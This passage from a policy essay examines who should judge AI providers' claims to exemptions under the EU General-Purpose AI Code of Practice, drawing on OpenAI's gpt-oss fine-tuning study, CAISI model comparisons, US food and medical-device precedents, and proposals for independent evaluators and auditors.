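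| Test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | 20% | Higher | Lower | Within the noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Lower | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published protocols) | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
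| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Significantly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on professional-level challenges, the tuned version scored within the margin of error of the original and three percentage points below o3. Other techniques, such as letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four points. None of the models could complete an attack unaided in any of five simulated networks.

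Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking, and OpenAI then released the weights.

The paper and the model card differ on some details. Wallace and colleagues put the tuned model one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while the model card names o3 as the best performer on that test. The paper also implies that hints helped some models in the simulated networks, whereas the card states that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The first difference may be because the researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card covers the released one. The discrepancies are small, but a similarity claim can depend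 on a one-point gap, and a reader with only the two documents cannot tell which is right.

The study would not have supported either exemption for gpt-oss itself. The model was not inferior to the open-weight models in biology, where OpenAI found that no single open model consistently beat the others. It also probably would not have counted as similarly safe to o3, although it mostly scored lower, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

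The method would suit a security claim, though. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They expected most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss, which made them more confident in any result where a rival still performed better. A provider that wants to show its model is inferior could likewise do all it can to draw out its own model's capabilities, test the open-weight model as downloaded, and claim the exemption only if the open-weight model still performs better.

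### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI used outside reviewers as well as its own staff. It gave METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. It added training data on finding errors in protocols, introduced a new protocol test whose answers were not online, and replaced an outdated virology test.

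METR (2025) explained that its review concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which the earlier model, o3, had not already beaten the experts. A mistake in that test could therefore have changed the conclusion about whether a model had High capability. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

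OpenAI told METR that it had adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations, but METR counted 8 in its own table. OpenAI required the recommendations to be feasible within 14 business days and had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR made that edit but did not change its conclusions.

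METR's most urgent requests included clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had set them. METR could help improve the tests, but without the thresholds it could not check whether the scores justified the verdict.

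The study is good evidence that providers know their models best, because an outsider would have found it very hard to repeat the work without OpenAI's training methods, its private data and a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. It is weaker evidence for letting providers decide alone. The reviewers found gaps in the study even though the researchers were capable and had every reason to expect public scrutiny, and most exemption claims will attract far less attention than the release of OpenAI's open-weight models.

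The researchers later presented the study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the study is now more useful for its method than as a guide to current risk. Wallace and colleagues also gave a warning that applies to the Code. If each developer compares its model only with those already available, a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous capabilities without any single release looking like a large step. They therefore recommended also considering the absolute level of risk.

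### Whether providers have used the exemptions

Public documents are a poor guide to how providers have used the exemptions so far. Models that rely on the similarity exemption are the most likely to have no published summary of their Model Report, because the exemption removes the duty to publish one. But a missing summary does not prove that a company claimed the exemption, since other models may not need a summary either. A published summary need not mention a security claim.

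A company's safety framework, which sets out its general approach, might mention the exemptions without showing whether any model relies on them. METR's template framework includes both exemptions. In one passage, the provider promises external evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model "unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer". A provider could copy this wording before it had a model that qualified.

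Companies also describe their compliance voluntarily. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. But a company chooses what to include in such a statement, and it has no obvious reason to publicise a decision to protect a model less. Neither supporters nor critics of self-assessment can therefore point to a public record of whether companies have claimed the exemptions honestly or abused them.

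### Checks inside the company

Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk within the company, is the strongest safeguard the Code itself adds to self-assessment, and neither exemption lifts it. It requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board or a similar body assurance that the risk management is adequate (Samwald et al.).

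A signatory can choose its own structure, but the Code presumes that it has met this requirement if it follows a suggested one. In that structure, a board committee oversees risk, and executives, such as the head of research or product, manage it. A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their work and must not also run research or product development. An internal audit function checks the arrangements, with outside help "as appropriate". Smaller companies can use a simpler version, with one board member responsible for oversight and no separate audit function.

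This structure could catch a bad exemption claim. Suppose a product team wants to launch a model quickly and reports that it is no riskier than the last one. The risk officer could ask for the scores, the auditors could check whether the team chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, and the board's risk committee could reject the claim. However, Samwald and colleagues do not specifically require any of these people to review a claim to either exemption, so a company would have to add that step to its own procedures.

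The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote what the Code calls a healthy risk culture. Suggested signs of such a culture include that staff are allowed to challenge decisions about risk, that anonymous surveys find employees comfortable raising concerns, and that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. An engineer who thinks a model is stronger than its reported scores should therefore be able to say so.

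To clarify these duties, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of Commitment 8, on 28 October 2026. The analysis concentrates on how companies should divide the four responsibilities, because clarification is most needed there. It interprets the wording in light of its context and purpose, draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. A checklist like this could be a convenient place to require a second signature on exemption claims.

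Internal checks work best against haste and honest mistakes. They are less reliable when the whole company would gain from the same answer, because the risk officer, the auditors and the product team all work for it.

### The objection from self-interest

The main objection to self-assessment is that the company judging a claim saves money if the claim succeeds. A provider that calls its model inferior avoids the cost of the Code's security measures, and one that calls its model similarly safe avoids weeks of outside testing. A provider can get the answer it wants without lying if it stops looking once the results are convenient, for instance by testing its own model half-heartedly.

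US food law has long had a similar arrangement. Since 1958, companies have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new food additives, but not for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for their intended use. A company can decide for itself that its substance meets this standard and start selling it, and notifying the FDA is voluntary.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system in 2010. It found that the FDA's oversight did not help ensure the safety of all new substances in this category. The FDA reviewed only the decisions that companies chose to submit and generally had no information about the others. The GAO recommended that companies give the FDA basic information about each decision, such as the substance's identity and intended uses, and that the FDA find ways to limit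 conflicts of interest among the experts companies consult. The FDA kept notification voluntary when it finalised its rules in 2016. In March 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would end the route that lets companies skip notification.

The GAO showed that the regulator had no way of knowing whether companies lied about their ingredients, not that they routinely did. The security exemption closely resembles the food rule in this way. The similarity exemption resembles it much less, because the provider has to send the AI Office a written justification. In one respect the food rule is stricter than Commitment 6, because a food company has to show that experts in general would agree with it, while a provider only has to conclude that its own model is inferior.

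The AI Office has an easier task than the FDA in other ways. Few companies develop models with systemic risk, so it could write to all of them and ask whether they have claimed an exemption. The FDA has to deal with a whole industry and a vast number of ingredients.

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that a company has good reasons to be honest even if nobody checks its claim in advance. It risks a fine if it breaches the Act, and an employee can report a doubtful claim. If a model's weights are stolen, the Code of Practice requires the signatory to tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, and later to analyse the causes. A provider that had guarded the model lightly would then have to explain why. For a large company, the possible fine and the embarrassment could easily outweigh the savings from a dishonest claim.

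This reply is convincing for similarity claims, because the AI Office has the provider's reasoning on file and can consult it at any time. It is less convincing for security claims, because if the AI Office does not ask, it may first hear of the exemption after a theft, and a fine would not recover the weights. The damage would be small if the model really was weaker than one anybody could download, but large if the provider had badly misjudged it. The GAO's remedy would solve much of this problem with little effort. The provider could still decide, but would send the AI Office a short note naming the open-weight model and giving both sets of scores.

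## The case for giving the judgement to the AI Office

The AI Office could ask every provider the same question and check the answers with the same tests. A provider that assesses itself picks the rival model, the benchmarks and the settings, so two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite conclusions about whether they are exempt.

The AI Office also receives competing companies' Model Reports without the redactions allowed in published summaries, so it sees material that no single provider sees. If a provider claims that its model is no riskier than a rival's closed model, the AI Office may be the only outside body that holds both reports. The AI Office also saves no money when a claim succeeds. A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. But when a provider exempts itself, there is no official decision to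 challenge.

### Three possible arrangements

Under prior approval, a provider would send its comparison to the AI Office and wait for an answer before relying on an exemption. With a published list, the AI Office would name the reference models and tests it accepts, and a provider whose results met the conditions could use the exemption immediately. Under later review, the provider decides first and the AI Office can overrule it.

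Nobody appears to have publicly proposed prior approval for either exemption. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the call concerned the most advanced models, and the security exemption is for weaker ones.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* came closer to making this case in a statement that accompanies it. They wanted "a rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting a model's systemic-risk status, which the Commission already decides under Article 52. A provider whose challenge succeeded would not need either exemption.

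No one is known to have argued for the published list in full either, although some researchers have asked for parts of it. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that no standards existed to ensure the quality of model evaluations, and proposed an EU taskforce to develop them. Such standards could specify which tests providers should use, but not which models they should compare.

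EU law already provides for later review, so supporters of such review include the legislators who gave the Commission its powers. It is unclear whether the AI Office has the information and staff to use those powers.

### Why providers' own results are hard to compare

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, Tech Policy Press, November 2026) makes the case for a common framework. It argues that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using providers' own definitions, which the Office has little power over and cannot easily compare. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions.

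The essay gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. That choice risks overstating the model's ability. A provider that wanted an exemption could instead count its own model's refusals as failures, which would give a lower score for the same behaviour.

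In an essay, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which providers have to make such judgements. Lena opposes having the AI Office set fixed safety standards, because the technology moves too fast. Providers would record what they decided at each point and why, so the AI Office could see which companies regularly differ from the rest. An entry on refusals would let an official spot the trick described above, but providers would still be free to use the trick.

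*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 paper by the research organisation GovAI, reported a similar problem: evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The paper recommended a standardised format for reporting how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

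GovAI also found that evaluations focus on the version a company offers to the public and cover "trusted access" programmes, in which selected customers get a model on different terms, less consistently. If those customers have a version with fewer safeguards, a comparison of the public versions could leave out the riskier one.

### How the US government compares models

The United States already has a public body that compares models with a common set of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models alongside American ones, beginning in 2025 with three models from DeepSeek. The table summarises four later evaluations, including the most recent, which CAISI conducted with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

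| Open-weight model | Published | Capability tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 benchmarks | Below leading US models in hacking and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 hacking benchmark and 1 simulated network | Well below the best US models, but above GLM-5.2 |

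The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation shows why it matters who runs the tests. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit a conclusion, and some of them were not public.

A score that overstates an open-weight model's capabilities makes it easier for providers of closed models to claim the security exemption, because their own models look weaker by comparison. A provider that relied on DeepSeek's figures could have concluded that its model was inferior to V4 Pro, even though CAISI's tests would have put it ahead. The AI Office could prevent this by testing each leading open-weight model once and publishing the scores for every provider to use. It would have to keep some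 test questions secret, since developers might otherwise train their models on them.

CAISI combines the benchmarks into one number with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and it estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

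where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the odds that Opus would solve a given task were about three times as high.

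GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model from OpenAI in the same evaluation, is a plausible candidate for the security exemption. It scored 749 overall. It equalled V4 Pro on two of the nine benchmarks, scored lower on six, and had no result on the other. But the margins of error of the two models' overall scores overlap, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. An official would still have to decide whether a gap this small is enough.

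Other cases are less clear. CAISI (2025) gave Kimi K2 Thinking higher scores than Anthropic's closed model Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and a test of graduate-level science. Opus 4 was ahead on the other five tests, including both hacking tests, where it scored 67% against 51% and 47% against 40%. The AI Office could not tell from a neutral table of scores whether Opus 4 was inferior unless it also had a rule for weighing one area against another.

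The choice of test can even reverse which model counts as less capable. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad text ranking by Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, was about to let anyone download it. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.8 had scored 38% on the same benchmark in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). If each provider chooses its own test, a company could use Arena's ranking to justify weaker protection against theft for a model that is better at hacking than any model available for download.

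Government tests also depend on small choices. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to rule out errors in its own set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in that report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, perhaps because the set-up had changed. This small difference would matter if an exemption depended on a gap of two or three points.

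Other organisations have reached similar estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which CAISI had also found to be its equal in hacking. In longer simulated attacks, it matched only the older Opus 4.5. Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

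AISI acknowledged that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get their best possible performance. For a security claim, this errs on the safe side, since it makes a closed model less likely to look inferior.

CAISI's work shows that a public body can compare models in enough detail to test an exemption claim, but not how well this would work if the results had legal consequences. No company's duties depend on CAISI's scores, so companies have had little reason to dispute them or to hold back a model's performance.

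### What the AI Office can do in practice

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers took effect, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 31 July 2026, the EU announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

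The chairs and vice-chairs of the chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the AI Act as a whole. Even if all 38 newcomers joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people. The chairs also wanted the Commission to copy AISI, which has recruited researchers from leading AI companies by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly.

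Pay has been a particular problem. Transformer's early report *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that recent job postings offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at top AI companies can earn millions. At that time, applications had closed for the post of lead scientific adviser, whose job includes evaluating general-purpose models, but the AI Office had not yet filled it.

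The AI Office does not have to do all the testing itself. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, including help evaluating the main systemic risks in the Code. These contractors, the independent experts and the scientific panel could include specialists whom the AI Office cannot afford to employ permanently, though its own staff still have to judge their work.

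The AI Office has also invited evaluators to a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. In an embedded evaluation, outside testers work inside the company, where they can use its tools and question its staff. For an exemption claim, they could watch the provider test both models instead of reconstructing the comparison from a report. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Bede (2026) reported in *Tanács Zoltán* on 1 December that the Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács had also called for an international agreement on developing AI safely.

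Getting access has been harder than one might expect from these plans. In 2026, the Commission spent months negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. During the talks, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, but by contrast he could report only "good exchanges" with Anthropic, as quoted in Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*.

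On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Reports measured the delay in the EU's access to Claude Mythos 5 from different starting points. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counted five months of negotiations. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted from the release to selected partners. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and the EU still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1. A regulator cannot check a claim about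 a new model if it only has access to the previous one.

Anthropic may not have been entirely free to decide. The Euronews headline *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) suggests that in June the company needed permission even to serve some US customers. The AI Office was not the only public body to face difficulties. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

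This episode is weaker evidence against the AI Office than it may seem. The model went to ENISA for cybersecurity work, not to the AI Office for a compliance check, and most of the negotiations took place before August 2026, when the Commission could not yet demand access. Even after the Commission gained its new powers, however, another five weeks passed before ENISA had the model. The episode is a good reason for the AI Office to arrange access in advance rather than start negotiating when it doubts a claim.

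### The precedent of medical devices

US medical device law gives a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a similar judgement to make. Under the "510(k)" procedure, which dates from 1976, a manufacturer can avoid a full review of a device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The manufacturer chooses the predicate, but it can't sell the device until the FDA agrees that the two are substantially equivalent.

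The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. In 1996, the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a submission under this procedure, compared with 1,200 hours on a full approval.

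A device that passes can become the predicate for the next one. Each device may differ only slightly from its predicate, but the differences add up, and nobody has to compare the latest device with the first in the chain. Many of the oldest devices were already on sale in 1976 and had never gone through a full review either.

The best-known example is the ASR XL, a metal hip implant that the FDA cleared without requiring a clinical trial. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced a chain of claimed equivalence linking it to 95 devices over more than five decades in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The chain included some early hip implants that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often.

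The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the procedure at the FDA's request. In 2011, it concluded that a test of equivalence to earlier devices could not reliably establish that a new device was safe and effective, and it recommended a new system. It did not conclude that devices cleared this way were generally unsafe. The FDA disagreed with the recommendation and kept the procedure. In 2018, the agency reported that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on comparison with devices more than ten years old, and it began looking for ways to encourage manufacturers to use newer ones.

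The similarity exemption has both features that caused trouble. It accepts older reference models that nobody has fully assessed, and it does not expressly forbid chains. The Code is stricter in one respect because it has a six-month rule for reference models that lose their status, whereas a US device generally keeps its clearance even if the manufacturer of its predicate recalls that product.

The FDA made the decision at every step in the hip implant's history, so moving the judgement to a regulator would not stop drift on its own. The AI Office would also need to change what providers may compare their models with. It could publish a list of only those reference models that had passed the full assessment, so that every claim would be only one step from a fully assessed model. The security exemption does not have this problem with drift, because each claim refers directly to an open-weight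 model that anyone can test.

### Delay, thin staffing and political pressure

CAISI's record suggests that the release delays people usually object to in prior approval could be short if the tests were ready. CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model came out and those for GLM-5.2 after 22 days. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took only a week, although it was preliminary and relied on few tests.

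Waiting for the AI Office would also be harder for a provider that claims the similarity exemption than for one that claims the security exemption. A provider that claims the security exemption could launch its model on time and keep its security measures in place until the AI Office replied. A provider that claims similarity would have to postpone the release or start looking for evaluators in case the AI Office refused, because external evaluation has to happen before launch. A published list would avoid this problem for any model that clearly met the conditions.

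The AI Office's thin staffing is a more serious objection. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could cross the computing threshold within a few years. Most of the additional models would be well behind the frontier, so requiring prior approval could make the Office spend much of its time on the models that matter least.

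Virkkunen said in October 2026 that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). She also said that proper testing needed highly qualified people, experience and time.

One reply is to increase capacity. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called on Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Another reply is that most exemption claims would need much less work than a full evaluation. The AI Office could reuse its scores for the leading open-weight models, accept claims on the basis of documents when the capability gap is wide, and test only the close cases itself.

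Political pressure could affect the AI Office's decisions. Most of the leading closed models come from American companies, and Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports that the US government has urged other countries to avoid the EU's approach to regulating AI. McNeil noted that large EU fines on US technology companies had already annoyed President Trump. The Commission might therefore hesitate to reject an American company's claim. It might also be tempted to treat a European company more leniently.

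CAISI has faced a similar problem. When NIST published CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, it quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A reader could reasonably suspect the agency wanted a particular result. However, CAISI published its scores and much of its method, and it also reported when Chinese models did well. British testers later reached a similar result for GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

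In an interview with Axios, Virkkunen answered American criticism by saying that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns. This may ease the general dispute over regulation, but it would not protect an individual decision from pressure. Court review offers some protection, though mostly to companies, because a company can challenge a refusal while the public is unlikely to hear about a lenient approval. If the AI Office published its tests and thresholds in advance, favouritism would be easier to detect, so a published list is less exposed to political pressure than case-by-case approvals.

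## The case for giving the judgement to independent evaluators

An independent evaluator doesn't save money if a provider's claim succeeds or risk a trade dispute if it fails. Specialist organisations also have skills that the AI Office would struggle to hire, as SecureBio and METR showed in their work on the gpt-oss study. An organisation that works with several companies can compare their methods, so it is more likely to notice when one makes an unusually weak effort.

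Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed external evaluation because it brings in a wider range of expertise and helps people trust that the results are objective. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough experts or match the pace of AI development. They would have private organisations do most of the checking, while public authorities set minimum requirements, accredit the auditors and act against negligent ones. They also think it safer not to concentrate oversight of AI in a single institution. Under this plan, the AI Office would keep an important role, supervising the people who check the claims.

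### Evaluators and auditors

An evaluator tests the model, whereas an auditor checks the provider's evidence and reasoning. If a provider claimed an exemption, an evaluator would run benchmarks on both models. An auditor would ask why the provider chose its benchmarks, whether it ran others without reporting them, and whether its engineers knew of a difference that the scores did not show.

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as both evaluation and verification, done with deep access to non-public information. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or a company, and verification checks whether a specific claim is true. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also thinks outsiders can be useful for confirming that a company's internal tests effectively measure the relevant capabilities and risks.

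Checking a claim to the security exemption mainly requires an evaluator, because the claim concerns only capabilities. One of the two models is free to download, and the provider can offer access to the other without handing over its weights. Checking a similarity claim also requires an auditor, because one condition is that the provider knows of no difference that could materially increase the risk. Benchmarks can't measure what a company knows, so someone would have to read internal records and talk to the staff.

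METR's review of the gpt-oss study was closer to an audit than an evaluation, because METR examined OpenAI's methods and results. But METR did not see OpenAI's thresholds, and an auditor of a similarity claim would face the same problem if the provider did not disclose its safety margin.

### How a similarity claim removes its own check

Outside evaluators are most likely to discover that a model is riskier than its provider believes. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, however, the provider does not need them if it has already concluded that the model is similarly safe. The AI Office receives a written justification, but the provider both writes it and runs the tests it relies on.

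A mistake in the comparison removes the outside test that would probably have exposed it. The rule is not logically circular, though, since a model can meet the conditions in Appendix 2 whether or not an outsider has tested it.

Outsiders may not have tested the reference model either. It may predate the Code, or its provider may have searched for external evaluators, been unable to appoint any, and assessed the model without them. A company could therefore follow the Code in full and still launch a model without outside testing, based on its similarity to another model that no outsider had tested.

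This exception is easy to overlook. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published two days after the Code, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI praised the external evaluation requirement as an answer to worries about companies "grading their own homework". His quotation of the requirement stops before the word "unless", which introduces the exception.

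The security exemption does not create the same gap. A provider that claims only this exemption must still have external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, including its ability to help with cyberattacks, and must include any available reports from them in the Model Report. The evaluators do not have to test the open-weight model or say which model is better. But the AI Office could compare their scores with its own scores for leading open-weight models, provided the tests were the same. This check is not available if the provider also claims similarity.

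One remedy would be to let an independent evaluator check the comparison without repeating the full evaluation. For a similarity claim, the evaluator would choose the benchmarks, rerun a random part of each on both models, and read the provider's reasons for expecting no new route to harm. For a security claim, the evaluator would run the same few tests on the provider's model and the open-weight one. The British and American institutes completed their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in only a week, whereas under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most full evaluations.

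A provider could object that finding an evaluator takes longer than the check, so even a small check would cancel much of the time the exemption saves. A standing contract would solve most of this, since the same evaluator could check each new variant. The more serious weakness is that a quick check would probably miss a difference the provider had deliberately hidden. It would still catch a wrong score or a badly chosen benchmark, which makes it considerably better than no outside check.

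### Who counts as independent and qualified

Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" evaluator as one that is independent of the signatory and its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies in place.

The definition does not specify when a fee becomes financial dependence, and the Code sets no percentage. A university laboratory that gets a small part of its budget from a provider would surely count as independent, but a start-up that earns half its revenue from one provider probably should not.

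Evaluators must also have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models. Samwald and colleagues suggest possible signs of competence for evaluation teams in general: a relevant PhD or recognised publications, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years of work in the field. A small organisation might meet these standards for biology but not for hacking, so a provider may need several evaluators for one model.

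A provider that fails to appoint qualified evaluators can go ahead without them if it started looking early and promptly notified those it identified. It must then account for the uncertainty from the missing outside tests when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not specifically require this of a provider that claims similarity, although that provider must leave a safety margin in its comparison.

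The second waiver depends on the provider failing to appoint evaluators, whatever the cause, so a provider might meet this condition because it offered poor pay or unreasonable terms. It would have to justify using the waiver in its Model Report, and an official could then ask what it had offered.

The AI Office is now trying to make the criteria more precise. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it proposed requirements for external evaluators, as part of a plan to score them on qualification and independence. Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes the feedback as positive, though participants raised some questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management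 independence. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in a written report, which it presents as its current view and may revise as the field develops.

Financial independence was always likely to need clarification, because organisations often gain experience of frontier models by working with the companies that build them. A score could deal with this better than a pass or fail, because it would let the AI Office distinguish an expert evaluator with one small contract from an equally expert one that could not survive without its main client.

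The invitation to the workshop, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), excluded the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. The workshop focused on evaluators that providers engage, so better scoring would help with a similarity claim only if the provider first had to engage an evaluator.

The AI Office will hold its workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the workshop includes a question about who could grade embedded evaluators, and suggests the AI Office as one possibility. It also includes questions about how long a provider may delay or redact a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period.

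### Proposals for auditing AI companies

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. He wants to stop AI companies from marking their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

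Brundage and colleagues at AVERI and dozens of other organisations propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Works at the peak of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
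| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

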